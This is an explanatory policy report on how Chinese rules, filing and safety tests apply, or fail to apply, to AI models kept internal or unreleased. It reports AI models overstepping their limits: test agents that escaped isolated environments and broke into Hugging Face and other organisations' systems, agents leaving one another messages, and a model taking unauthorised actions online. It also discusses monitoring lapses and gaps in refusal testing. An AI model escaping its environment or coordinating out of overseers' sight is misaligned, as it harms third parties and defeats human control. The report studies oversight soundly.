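# Chinese oversight of AI models that are not released to the public

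## Non-public AI models and the bodies that regulate AI in China

China regulates generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images, audio or video, mainly when companies offer it to the public. The central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), the country's main binding rule on generative AI, require a company whose chatbot could sway public opinion to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. But a developer may keep its most capable model internal for months before releasing it, and some models are never released. It is much less clear whether the state oversees models while they are internal than whether it oversees finished chatbots.

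### Five states of a non-public model

A non-public model is one that the general public can neither use nor download, such as a model kept on a company's internal server. Its size and capability don't matter. Even a very powerful model is public if anyone can download its weights (the learned numbers that make the model work), whether or not its developer runs a service on it.

The earliest case is a model still in training. In much current training, the model writes code or works through a task on an isolated virtual computer, and the developer's software rewards it for results. A half-trained model can therefore already take actions, some of them unwanted.

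Other models are finished but not released. The developer may want to test the model further, may judge it too dangerous or too expensive to sell, or may have built it purely as an experiment.

Developers use many of their AI models internally before making them available to anyone else, which researchers call internal deployment. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) define it as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. They distinguish it from development because the system is already performing tasks and producing value, typically by writing software, running experiments or analysing the company's data.

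A developer can also share a model with chosen partners. In April 2026 Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, offered Mythos Preview to selected organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing. Its own staff had already had access to the model for at least six weeks. In early 2023 Baidu, the Chinese search company, opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to invited users only, according to the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. The boundary between this kind of sharing and public release is unclear, because no technical feature determines how many invited users count as the public.

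The non-public model that is easiest to overlook is a less restricted version of a public one. Customers get a model that refuses harmful requests and has content filters. Inside the company, as Kwon and Casper describe, researchers often use a "helpful-only" version that complies with any request. It may also have permissions that no customer gets, such as write access to code or the ability to start training runs. This internal version has different risks from the well-known public product, which may have passed every review.

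One model can be in several of these states at once. A company might sell a filtered version, give partners access to a stronger one, and let its engineers use the unfiltered original. Whether the model is under oversight can therefore depend on the version and how it is used.

### How a model can do harm before release

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that a model should not be assumed harmless just because no outsider can use it. A company does know who its employees are and controls the machines, and Kwon and Casper note that firms accept weaker safeguards in-house for that reason. How much this reduces the risk depends on how the harm would occur.

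Theft is the simplest risk. A model's weights are a file, and anyone who copies it can run the model on other hardware, remove its safeguards and keep it permanently. METR thinks that merely storing the weights of a powerful system could pose an unacceptable security threat. Acharya and Delaney, in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, add that internal models may be well ahead of public ones in fields such as cybersecurity and biotechnology, which makes them attractive to spies and criminals. Giving partners access to a model increases the security risk even when the weights are not moved. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, from the newsletter Attack Surface AI, cites reports that an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day Project Glasswing began.

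Insiders can misuse an AI system without breaking into it, because staff can sometimes change its instructions, behavioural guidelines or connections to other tools. Kwon and Casper warn that an employee with those permissions could direct the system toward a harmful goal, either on purpose or by accident with a badly written prompt.

The third route, in which an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) acts outside its test environment, was mostly theoretical until the summer of 2026. That July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models being tested for hacking ability had escaped an isolated environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were running with reduced safeguards because the test was meant to measure everything they could do. The one that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended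 to release, so no review tied to a public launch would have covered it.

The timeline matters most for oversight. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the behaviour to training runs in May, when agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving one another messages. A monitoring tool raised an alert in late June, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own models four days later.

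Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had reached the internet and entered the systems of real organisations. One involved an internal research model. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) puts most of the blame on a misconfigured test environment, which had internet access although the company had told the models it did not. It also reports that the research model, unlike an older one, stopped by itself once it concluded that its target was real. This is mildly reassuring about the model but less so about detection, since the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed anything.

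Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case at a government tester, the UK AI Security Institute, where a Claude model that had deliberately been given internet access took unauthorised actions online. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped together quite different failures, but that they had one thing in common: "they weren't being monitored." None of these cases is Chinese, but a Chinese developer who tests a similarly capable model with its safeguards off faces the same engineering problem.

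The remaining route is slower and harder to see. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) observe in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that developers increasingly use their best models to automate AI research. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Anthropic's chief executive that AI was already writing about 90% of the company's code. A system that edits training code and launches training runs helps shape its successor, and could pass a flaw or bad habit on to later models before anyone notices. Progress may also speed up without outsiders being able to tell. Kwon and Casper argue that no single check, such as an input filter or a periodic audit, captures the combined risk when one AI system calls on others and alters the code they depend on.

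### Who regulates AI in China

China has no general AI law and no dedicated AI regulator. The national legislature put AI legislation on its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*, a guide for lawyers, records no official draft. Several bodies divide the work of regulating AI, each building on powers it already had.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) leads AI regulation in China. It began as a regulator of online content and, according to Carnegie, expanded into cybersecurity, data and algorithms between 2020 and 2022. It runs the algorithm filing system and the security assessments, and it has led the drafting of most AI-specific rules. Its background in online content helps explain why so many of those rules concern the content that AI systems produce for users.

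The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) promotes the AI industry and helps write technical standards and ethics rules. The Ministry of Science and Technology is responsible for research policy. It led the national AI plan of 2017 but then lost influence to the CAC, which may matter for non-public models because a model in a laboratory looks more like research than online content. The Ministry of Public Security handles AI-enabled fraud, hacking and other crime, often with the CAC. The Ministry of Commerce has a narrower role, administering export controls that can affect a model that crosses the border even if the public never uses it.

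Seven bodies signed the Interim Measures, and the Ministry of Commerce was not among them. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, signed second, after the CAC. Carnegie treats this as a sign of the commission's growing influence, since officials in Beijing judge influence partly by the order of signatures.

Much of the technical detail comes from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, which works under the CAC's direction. After the CAC and its co-signatories published the Interim Measures, TC260 wrote the documents setting out what companies' security assessments should contain. It also publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding guide to AI risks.

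It is not clear which of these bodies would examine a dangerous unreleased model. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* adds the foreign ministry, the Ministry of State Security and the armed forces to the list of interested parties. It describes China's problem as parallel to that of the United States, where no single institution is clearly responsible for evaluating models or deciding whether to release them. According to Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, the Chinese side at the two governments' 2024 talks on AI included the foreign ministry, the science ministry, the planning commission, the CAC and MIIT.

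### What force each instrument has

Chinese authorities publish laws, measures, standards, frameworks and "opinions" on AI. These differ greatly in legal force, though they can look equally official in translation. The National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) ranks laws and rules, and its *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) sets the status of standards.

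| Instrument | Who issues it | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | The National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Binding, and superior to everything below |
| Departmental rule | The CAC and ministries, alone or jointly | Binding, but only within the bounds of higher law |
| Mandatory national standard (GB) | The State Council, or a body it authorises | Binding on the products and services it covers |
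| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | The national standards authority | Voluntary, though regulators often use it as a benchmark |
| Guidance and policy opinions | TC260, the CAC, ministries | No legal duty; shows what officials expect |

The administrative regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet, rank below statutes and above departmental rules. Most AI-specific rules are departmental rules. Under Article 91 of the Legislation Law, a department may not add to the obligations of citizens or companies unless a statute or a State Council instrument gives it grounds to do so. The CAC would therefore need such grounds to require a licence for training runs, including those for non-public models. The Interim Measures accordingly cite four statutes in their opening article and take most of their penalties from statutes. Where a subject falls under several departments, Article 92 calls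 for a joint rule or a State Council regulation, which is why AI rules tend to have many departments as signatories.

NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023) lists the bodies that can make departmental rules: the ministries and commissions, the agencies directly under the State Council that have regulatory authority, and, under an amendment made that year, other bodies named in a statute. A standards committee is not on the list, so nothing TC260 publishes is a departmental rule, however detailed.

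A provision in a high-ranking law does not necessarily impose a duty either. In 2025 the legislature added a clause on AI ethics, risk prevention and security supervision to the Cybersecurity Law, which is a statute. The newsletter AI Safety in China concluded that the clause introduced no new legal requirements. Ministries can still cite it when they write later rules.

Companies may not make, sell, import or provide products and services that fall short of a mandatory standard. This wording fits a chatbot on the market, but it is a poor fit for a model that never becomes a product or service. Article 28 of the Standardization Law does, however, extend the law's requirements to companies developing new products. Recommended standards are voluntary, but they can bind a developer even without a contract. A company must announce which standards it follows, its products and services must then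 meet them, and it bears civil liability if they do not.

The documents at the bottom of the table can still matter, even though they have no legal force. In May 2026 the CAC, MIIT and the planning commission jointly issued opinions on AI agents, which Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) interprets as the basis for a first policy framework dedicated to agents. A developer who ignores such a document breaks no law, but may be unprepared for the rule that follows.

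### Three questions to keep apart

Arguments about whether China "regulates" unreleased models often go wrong because the people arguing are answering different questions.

Whether a rule applies to a model depends on what counts as a service, the public, research or an export. The answer can differ between when a model is in training and after a partner company receives it.

A rule can bind developers tightly without addressing severe risk, meaning harm on the scale of mass-casualty weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of control (a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system). The mandatory standard GB 45438-2025, for example, covers labels on AI-generated content. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written after China's main AI conference, found that the authorities focused primarily on information security and content, and that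 the leading laboratories tended to treat safety as a compliance obligation. If that is right, a laboratory's clean compliance record is weak evidence of how it handles a model with dangerous abilities.

Chinese regulators are active in enforcement. Legal 500 describes a nationwide CAC campaign in April 2026 against missing filings, weak security reviews, poor handling of training data and unlabelled content, followed in June by a platform for public complaints. But complaints come from people who have seen a product. Kwon and Casper, writing about American and European rules, point out that a released system leads to user reports, press coverage and outside research, while internal use leads to none of these, so the regulator depends on what the company chooses to disclose. An authority could have full legal power over an in-house model without ever learning that it exists.

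## Deciding whether the generative AI rules cover a model

The Interim Measures, which the Chinese central government issued in July 2023, apply to a model only when someone uses it "to provide services to the public" in mainland China (Article 2). The same article excludes companies, research institutions, industry associations and similar bodies that develop or use generative AI but have not provided such services.

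Most non-public models are therefore outside the Measures. Coverage begins when the public can use a model, regardless of its abilities, so even a model that can break into computer networks is not covered while its developer keeps it in-house.

### What the exclusion does

The exclusion adds little, because the opening sentence of Article 2 already limits the Measures to services offered to the public. PwC's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) points out that services not offered to the public fall outside the Measures whether or not the provider is one of the listed bodies, and calls the wording imprecise.

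The exclusion also applies only to organisations that "have not provided" generative AI services to the public, and large developers such as Baidu and Alibaba have provided them for years. On a literal reading, a company with even one public chatbot could not rely on the exclusion, even for an experimental model that nobody outside the company has used. But such a company probably doesn't need the exclusion, because the opening sentence covers services and an unreleased model isn't a service. The official question-and-answer text on the Measures, available as the Fushun municipal government's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, supports this reading, since it describes the Measures as governing generative AI services.

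Once a model is launched, the Measures also cover how it was developed. Article 7 requires lawful sources for training data, and Article 8 requires clear rules for the people who label it. Both duties apply to "providers", which Article 22 defines as those who offer generative AI services. Article 19 lets inspectors ask a provider to explain where its training data came from and how its algorithms work. A company that never intends to launch its model has no such duties under the Measures, but one that does intend to launch has good reason to follow the rules during training, because it can't easily remove bad data afterwards. No authority looks at the model during training in either case.

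### How the April 2023 draft became the July text

The usual account, that the draft regulated the development of generative AI and the final text did not, rests largely on a translation. In *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translate the draft as applying to the "research, development, and use" of generative AI products "and to the provision of services to the public". Under that wording, the draft would have covered a laboratory as soon as it began training a model.

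Sun and Zeng, in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, consider this translation misleading. They argue that the Chinese text covered only those who develop or use generative AI products and also serve the public with them. A commentary published at the time by the law firm Zhong Lun, *要点解析丨《生成式人工智能服务管理办法(征求意见稿)》(双语)*, similarly concluded that internal use, research and use in production seemed to fall outside the draft. This reading is more convincing because the Chinese sentence has nothing corresponding to the second "to" in the translation. The draft also tied its security assessment to serving the public.

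So the scope narrowed less than people often suppose. The CAC and its co-signatories deleted the word "develop" and added the express exclusion. PwC thinks they also excluded companies that serve the public only indirectly, but other firms disagree. Separately, the draft required a security assessment for every public service, while the final text requires one only for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". According to Sun and Zeng, seven Chinese scholars had proposed this limit.

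There is good evidence that companies influenced the revision as a whole, but much less about who asked for the exclusion. Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, attribute several changes to feedback from companies including Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime, and from research institutes affiliated with bodies such as MIIT. 段, 蔡 and 金 (2023), in *平衡与发展*, a commentary from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, say that the exclusion itself was a response to public comments. They say it greatly reduced the compliance burden on model research and reassured companies that wanted to use generative AI in their own work but worried about breaking the rules.

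*Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), a New York Times report that ran in The Star, also mentions lobbying. Alice Zhu, a lawyer who has represented Alibaba, told the Times that some influential technology companies had succeeded in changing policies at the draft stage. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University said that China does not want strict rules to harm companies' incentives to innovate. Neither was speaking specifically about Article 2. The report also overstates one change by describing a draft that required all training data to reflect "core socialist values". The draft that the CAC published applied that requirement to the content a model generates.

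The dates suggest that the CAC did not resist very hard. Public comments closed on 10 May 2023, and the Chinese original of the Measures, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), gives 23 May as the date the agency approved them internally. That left only thirteen days for any dispute over principle, though the six other departments still had to agree and may have changed the wording before July.

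### Who counts as the public

The Measures do not define "the public." In *Key Takeaways from China's Finalized Generative Artificial Intelligence Measures*, Luo, Dan and Ponder (2023) expected officials to decide its meaning case by case until further guidance appeared.

**Staff use** is the easiest case to decide, because employees using their own company's model are not the public. Three years after the Measures took effect, Han Kun's *汉坤专递* (2026) still lists pure research and internal use as outside them. Article 2 does not limit what staff may do with the model or how much of the company's work they may give it.

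**Invitation-only tests** are harder to classify. 解 and 赵 (2023) warn in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, also from Han Kun, that calling something a test does not automatically exclude it, especially once the number of testers reaches a certain scale, which they don't specify. They also mention a 2017 draft on assessing new internet services from MIIT, which later co-signed the Measures. The draft expressly counted pilots and commercial trials as launching to the public, though it had not taken effect when they wrote. Who can join a test probably matters as well as how many. Fifty named researchers under contract look much less like the public than fifty people from a waiting list open to anyone.

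Supplying a model to **business customers** may bring it within the Measures, depending on what the customer does with it, according to 解 and 赵. If a bank uses the model in its customer-service chat, the developer is probably serving the public even though the bank is its only client. Pillsbury (2023), an American law firm, reads the exemption more broadly and applies it to services developed for use within an organisation or an industry. The closest source to a regulator's view is an expert opinion that the CAC published on its WeChat account, though it does not bind the CAC. According to Sun and Zeng, the opinion supported both internal use and the supply of generative AI technology between the kinds of bodies that Article 2 lists.

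**Interfaces sold to other firms** cause the most disagreement among lawyers. An application programming interface (API) lets another company's software send requests to a model that stays on the developer's machines. Article 22 counts supply through an API as providing a service, so Latham & Watkins (2023) treats a company that opens its model to direct service providers as a provider itself. Luo and colleagues, and Pillsbury, also think a broad reading covers both the original developer and the firm with the app, as long as the public ends up using the technology. PwC thinks only direct service counts, which is hard to reconcile with Article 22 because the buyers of an API are so often other companies.

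Official practice also favours the broader view. The Guangzhou municipal government's guide for companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, describes a lighter registration for public services that call a model through an API, on the assumption that the model itself has already been filed. But an API sold only for customers' internal work doesn't reach the public, so offering a model through an API should not by itself bring the model within the Measures.

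A model that the Interim Measures do not cover may still fall under older rules. Sun and Zeng note that China's regulations on recommendation algorithms and on "deep synthesis", which covers AI-generated or AI-altered media, apply to services whether the recipients are businesses, individuals or the public. 解 and 赵 explain that the deep synthesis rules also impose filing duties on companies that supply the underlying technology. But these rules concern internet information services, so they hardly apply to a model that only its developer's engineers use.

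**An overseas-only service** falls outside the wording of Article 2, even if a Chinese company runs it from Beijing, because the article covers services provided to the public in mainland China. *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评* (贾 and 龙, 2026) reads the same phrase in a later draft rule as covering supply within China and supply from abroad into China, which leaves out supply from China to the rest of the world.

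Zhong Lun could not tell whether the April draft covered only services designed for people in China or any service they could reach. Sun and Zeng think that the final text applies whenever the mainland public has access, wherever the provider is. Such access is hard to prevent completely. They describe ChatGPT logins on sale on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, even though OpenAI did not accept registrations from China. A Chinese developer that offers a product for users abroad but does not block mainland users effectively could therefore be covered without meaning to serve anyone in China.

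It is unsettled whether the Measures cover **published weights with no hosted service**. Sun and Zeng asked in 2023 whether the draft covered a model that was only offered for download and installation, and the final text did not resolve the question. Most of the duties in the Measures are written for someone who operates a service. A provider must sign agreements with registered users, handle complaints and stop illegal content from being generated. A developer who has only posted a file online cannot do any of this for the people who download it.

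On the other hand, Article 22 includes services provided by "other means", and the CAC does not require a service to be hosted. The July 2026 issue of Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, reports that seven generative AI services that run on mobile phones had completed filing. The comparison is limited, because a finished phone feature is very different from a file of weights. If another company downloads the weights and launches a chatbot, that company is plainly a provider. But the original developer could go from running a model on its own servers to releasing the weights worldwide without clearly coming under the Measures at any point.

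### One model from training to launch

Suppose a company in Hangzhou already runs a popular chatbot and starts training a stronger model in January. The Measures cover the chatbot but not the new model, even if the new model is already writing and running code during training. The company keeps records of its training data anyway, because it hopes to launch the model and officials may later ask about them.

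In April the company gives 3,000 engineers a version of the finished model without the usual refusals. They use it to write software and to run experiments on its successor. The Measures still do not apply, even though this is the kind of internal deployment that worries researchers most.

In June the company shares the model with a partner university laboratory and a partner medical research centre, under contracts that restrict it to their own research. The Measures probably do not cover this either. Both partners are the kind of body that Article 2 lists, and the expert opinion on the CAC's WeChat account supports treating supply between such bodies as outside the Measures.

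If the medical centre broke its contract and built a public website that used the model to answer patients' questions, it would become a provider on the day the site opened. On the reading that Latham & Watkins, Luo and colleagues, and Pillsbury describe, the company could become one too, possibly before it knew the site existed. PwC's narrower reading would exclude the company. When the Measures begin to apply could therefore depend on the terms of the partner contract and whether anyone checks that the partner follows them.

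If the partners keep to their contracts, the Measures begin to apply at public launch, say in November. They could apply sooner if the company first admits 20,000 people from an open waiting list, since a test of that size would be hard to call private. The company would also have to complete the security assessment and filing if its service could influence public opinion, a condition that 解 and 赵 advise companies to read broadly.

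Even in November, the rules cover only the public service. They do not cover the engineers' unrestricted version or the successor that version has been helping to build. An inspector who asked how the public service's algorithms worked might learn something about both, but Article 19 does not clearly entitle the inspector to examine either.

### A deliberate exemption or a rule about content

Officials may have left this gap deliberately, to avoid regulating research and internal use, or they may have been writing a rule about online content and never considered such models.

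The drafting gives some evidence that the exclusion was deliberate. Officials did not need to add an exclusion that was already implicit in the opening sentence, so they presumably wanted companies to notice it. The final text also gained provisions encouraging innovation and a commitment to "tolerant and cautious" regulation. The CAC could have written a broader rule, since its regulations on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis are not confined to services for the public. PwC suggests that the exclusion may have been meant to leave room for separate legislation on the listed bodies, in which case the exemption would be temporary.

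But the limit to public services probably predates the companies' complaints. If Sun and Zeng are right about the Chinese wording, it was already in the April draft. They connect it to the CAC's main worry, that people would use the technology to manipulate opinion and spread sensitive or false information. A model that the public can't use poses little risk of that kind. The duties fit the same worry, since providers must deal with illegal content, label generated content and answer complaints. None of these duties concerns the theft of model weights or an AI agent that escapes from its test environment.

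Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment drew a similar contrast in the New York Times report. California's AI law requires companies to plan for a system that exceeds human control or causes many deaths, while China's rules focus more on information control and data protection.

The two explanations are compatible if they apply to different parts of Article 2. Concern about content seems to have produced the limit to public services, and the wish to protect innovation seems to have produced the explicit reassurance. There is no sign in either case that officials weighed the dangers of a powerful in-house model and accepted them. The exclusion is therefore not good evidence that China judged such models safe, or that the government treats the exclusion as a principle it would be reluctant to revise.

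### Later rules, up to December 2026

The CAC appears to have published no amendment to the Interim Measures by early December 2026, and it still applies them. In May it announced 72 newly filed services and 49 newly registered applications, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026).

Newer rules on particular products have kept the same limit. In April 2026 the CAC and four other bodies issued measures on AI that imitates a human personality and forms a continuing emotional relationship with the user. Article 2, in the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), again covers services to the public in mainland China. Han Kun describes an April 2026 draft on digital humans in the same terms. Companion chatbots and virtual presenters are already consumer products, so these rules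 do not show that officials have reconsidered the limit for frontier models. The 2026 measures on ethics review are an exception because they apply to AI research and development.

The closest thing to a broader successor is a revision of China's general rules on internet information services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) released in July 2026 for a second round of comments that closed on 2 August. Yicai's *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* (2026) reports that the 94-article draft has a new section on services that use AI, including provisions on responding to larger AI security risks. The draft's scope clause, in the CAC's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见的通知* (2026), covers anyone engaged in internet information services in China and does not mention the public, which might settle some of the arguments about business customers. The new section could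 apply to a model running on a developer's internal servers only if the model counted as an internet information service. Merits & Tree reports that the national planning commission also said in July that it was speeding up work on a general AI law.

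## Filing a model before launch and what regulators learn

Filing (*bei'an*) is how Chinese officials examine a generative AI service before the public can use it. The developer sends test results and documents to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which publishes a list of the services it accepts. Officials could also learn something from this paperwork about models the developer does not release.

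### Filing, registration and the algorithm registry

Companies deal with three procedures that have similar names and cover overlapping services.

| Procedure | What it covers | Who handles it |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing (the older algorithm registry) | Algorithms that recommend, rank or generate content in internet services able to sway public opinion | The CAC, through an online system |
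| Generative AI filing (*bei'an*) | Generative AI services able to sway public opinion | The provincial CAC office, then the national CAC |
| Registration (*dengji*) | Apps and features that call a model which has already been filed | The local CAC office |

The algorithm registry dates from March 2022, when rules on recommendation algorithms took effect. Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* reports that companies enter the form of their service, its field of use, the type of algorithm and a self-evaluation. Before April 2023, 85% of new entries were for recommendation or search algorithms, so chatbots were a late addition. Han Kun lists content-generating algorithms among the types that the rules cover, so a public chatbot may appear both in this registry and on the list of filed generative AI services.

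Algorithm filing is due within ten working days after a service starts, according to the Guangzhou municipal government's guide. The guide describes generative AI filing as a filing for going online, and Legal 500 says providers must complete it before launch. However, Article 17 of the Interim Measures does not contain the words "before launch". It requires a security assessment under "relevant state provisions" and refers companies to the older algorithm rules for the filing itself. The wait for approval therefore seems to depend at least partly on how the CAC runs the procedure, and the CAC could probably make the procedure stricter without amending the Measures.

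Registration is simpler than filing. For example, a travel app that answers questions by calling a filed model registers with the local CAC office and does not repeat the whole filing.

### From self-assessment to a filing number

A company must file if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, but the Interim Measures don't define this condition. A general-purpose chatbot clearly meets it, while a narrow tool, such as one that finds faults in code, may not.

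The company then assesses its service, either in-house or through an outside assessor. The instructions first appeared in TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document usually called TC260-003. For each requirement, the company records whether the service conforms, does not conform, or the requirement does not apply, and attaches evidence. If the assessment is done in-house, the company's legal representative, the head of the safety assessment and the person responsible for the legal part must all sign the report.

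An application can proceed even if the service fails a requirement. Under TC260-003, the company can show that a different measure achieves the same effect, or describe how it plans to comply later. The overall conclusion of a report with some failures is that the service "partially" meets the requirements. The document contains no instruction to reject such a report, so the CAC decides.

The company submits the report to the provincial CAC office, which passes it to the national CAC. Officials can also test the service themselves. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), succeeded TC260-003. It is partly for regulators and outside testers, who can apply its methods by reading the company's records, interviewing staff and typing questions into the service. Neither document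 specifies how many questions officials should ask or requires the company to hand over the model's weights.

If the CAC accepts the service, it issues a number and publishes the entry. Once the service is online, the company must display the model's name and number in a prominent place or on its product page.

### The tests and their numbers

TC260-003 appeared in February 2024, and GB/T 45654-2025 took effect in November 2025. Some of the companies tested under the 2025 standard helped draft it, including DeepSeek, Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and MiniMax.

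Both documents list 31 risks. Eight involve content that violates "socialist core values", such as inciting separatism or promoting terrorism, and nine involve discrimination. Five are commercial violations, seven are violations of other people's rights, and the last two concern inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. A training item or an answer passes if it contains none of the risks.

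| What the company checks | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers, by hand | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| The model's answers, by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
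| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

These figures are the same in both documents, but the 2025 standard applies them slightly differently. TC260-003 required two separate software checks on the answers, one using keywords and one using a classification model (a program that sorts content into categories). The 2025 standard combines these checks and applies the training-data samples separately to text, images, audio and video. Only the 90% mark is in its main text, while the other figures in the table are in an appendix of reference methods.

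Companies also may not train a model on any data from a website or data supplier if more than 5% of the material from that source is illegal or "unhealthy".

The company writes the test questions itself. Its main question bank must hold at least 2,000, with at least 50 for each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and 20 for each of the other 14 risks. Those minimums add up to 1,130, so the company can decide what the remaining 870 cover. It also needs a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer. The questions it should answer include some on China's political system, history and culture, so a model that avoids every sensitive topic will fail.

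The standards define model-generated content as the model's output before any further processing. To reach the 90% mark, a company therefore has to train the model itself to give acceptable answers, rather than filter its output afterward.

Suppose a company tests a text-only chatbot under the 2025 standard. Reviewers ask it 1,000 questions and find one of the listed risks in 83 answers, so it passes with a score of 91.7%. Software finds problems in 96 of 1,000 answers, so it also passes that test, with 90.4%. The chatbot refuses 283 of the 300 questions it should refuse, or 94.3%, which is two short of the 285 needed for 95%. It also refuses 12 of the 300 questions it should answer, or 4%, which is within the limit.

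The chatbot fails because it refused two fewer questions than required, and the standard counts a model's output as compliant only if every result meets its threshold. The company can train it to refuse more readily, but it would then fail the last test if it wrongly refused four more questions there.

### Prohibited content and dangerous abilities

Some of the 31 risks come close to the dangers that worry AI safety researchers. A company could include questions about making explosives in the terrorism category, or about poisons in the category for harm to another person's health. But the pass marks are averages, which suit offensive content better than rare and very serious harm.

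A chatbot could fail a whole category and still pass the tests, unless the company had written more questions on that subject or officials found the weakness in their own testing. If a company's main bank holds exactly 2,000 questions, with the minimum of 50 on promoting terrorism, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 on terrorism. A chatbot that answered all 25 unacceptably and everything else well would score 97.5%. The refusal test would probably not catch the problem either. If its bank holds 500 questions, with the minimum of 20 on terrorism, a sample of 300 would contain about 12. A chatbot that answered those 12 and refused the rest would have a refusal rate of 96%, which also passes.

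TC260-003 did mention more extreme dangers. Providers were to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to its possible use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. But this passage is in chapter 4, and the assessment covers only chapters 5 to 8, so the company did not have to build a question bank or report a score for these dangers.

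The 2025 standard leaves the passage out, so the test methods most closely tied to filing no longer mention such dangers. TC260 discusses them in its voluntary Safety Framework, however, so the omission doesn't mean that officials stopped caring about them.

The standard's title can mislead English readers. CSET's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*, the Georgetown University research centre's translation of the May 2024 draft, notes that the Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security". Most of the listed risks concern content, discrimination and people's legal rights, although someone who reads "safety requirements" might expect tests of catastrophic risk.

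The method is also a poor fit for AI agents. Test questions show what a model will say, but not whether it could find an unknown flaw in a company's network and break in. The 2025 standard has no test in which a model uses tools or works through a long task. Its security provisions, such as checking for hidden backdoors and separating the training environment from the one that serves users, protect the model against attackers and prevent data leaks, so a developer could satisfy all of them without learning how well its model can hack.

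Asia Society concluded in its study of the early rules that the government's top priority was controlling information, and that companies had lighter duties before launch for other risks. The test numbers support that view. Filing gives officials useful evidence about whether a chatbot will produce prohibited content, but very little about whether the underlying model is dangerous.

### How many services have passed

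In China, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing and 955 apps or features had completed registration by 31 October 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). In September and October, the CAC added 133 filed services, and local offices registered 224 apps or features. Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) reported 124 new filings and 133 new registrations for July and August.

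The pace of filings has risen. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that 748 services had been filed and 435 registered by the end of 2025, with 446 of the filings made that year. The CAC therefore accepted 497 services in the first ten months of 2026, more than in all of 2025.

These figures count services, so they overstate the number of distinct models. According to Qian's *China's AI Landscape*, the registry includes services that run someone else's open-source model unchanged, as well as models that a company trained from scratch. Qian used more than 6,000 registry records, up to November 2025, to map who was building AI in China and where. The records are useful for studying public products, but a developer's unreleased model would not appear in them unless it also supported a public service.

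Officials have published less about how long filing takes. At a press conference on 28 February 2026, Beijing officials said the city's average filing time had fallen to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). They credited one-to-one guidance for applicants. Beijing had 216 filed models by then, the most in the country, but two months may not be typical of other provinces or of unusually capable models.

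During the delay, the developer's staff can keep using the finished model, but the public cannot.

The CAC announces completed filings but not applications that officials refused or companies withdrew, so its list doesn't reveal the acceptance rate. Formal refusals may be uncommon anyway, because one-to-one guidance gives companies a chance to correct problems and try again. The figures show that the CAC reviews many models, but not whether it has ever kept one off the market because of a dangerous ability.

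### What officials see of a model's earlier life

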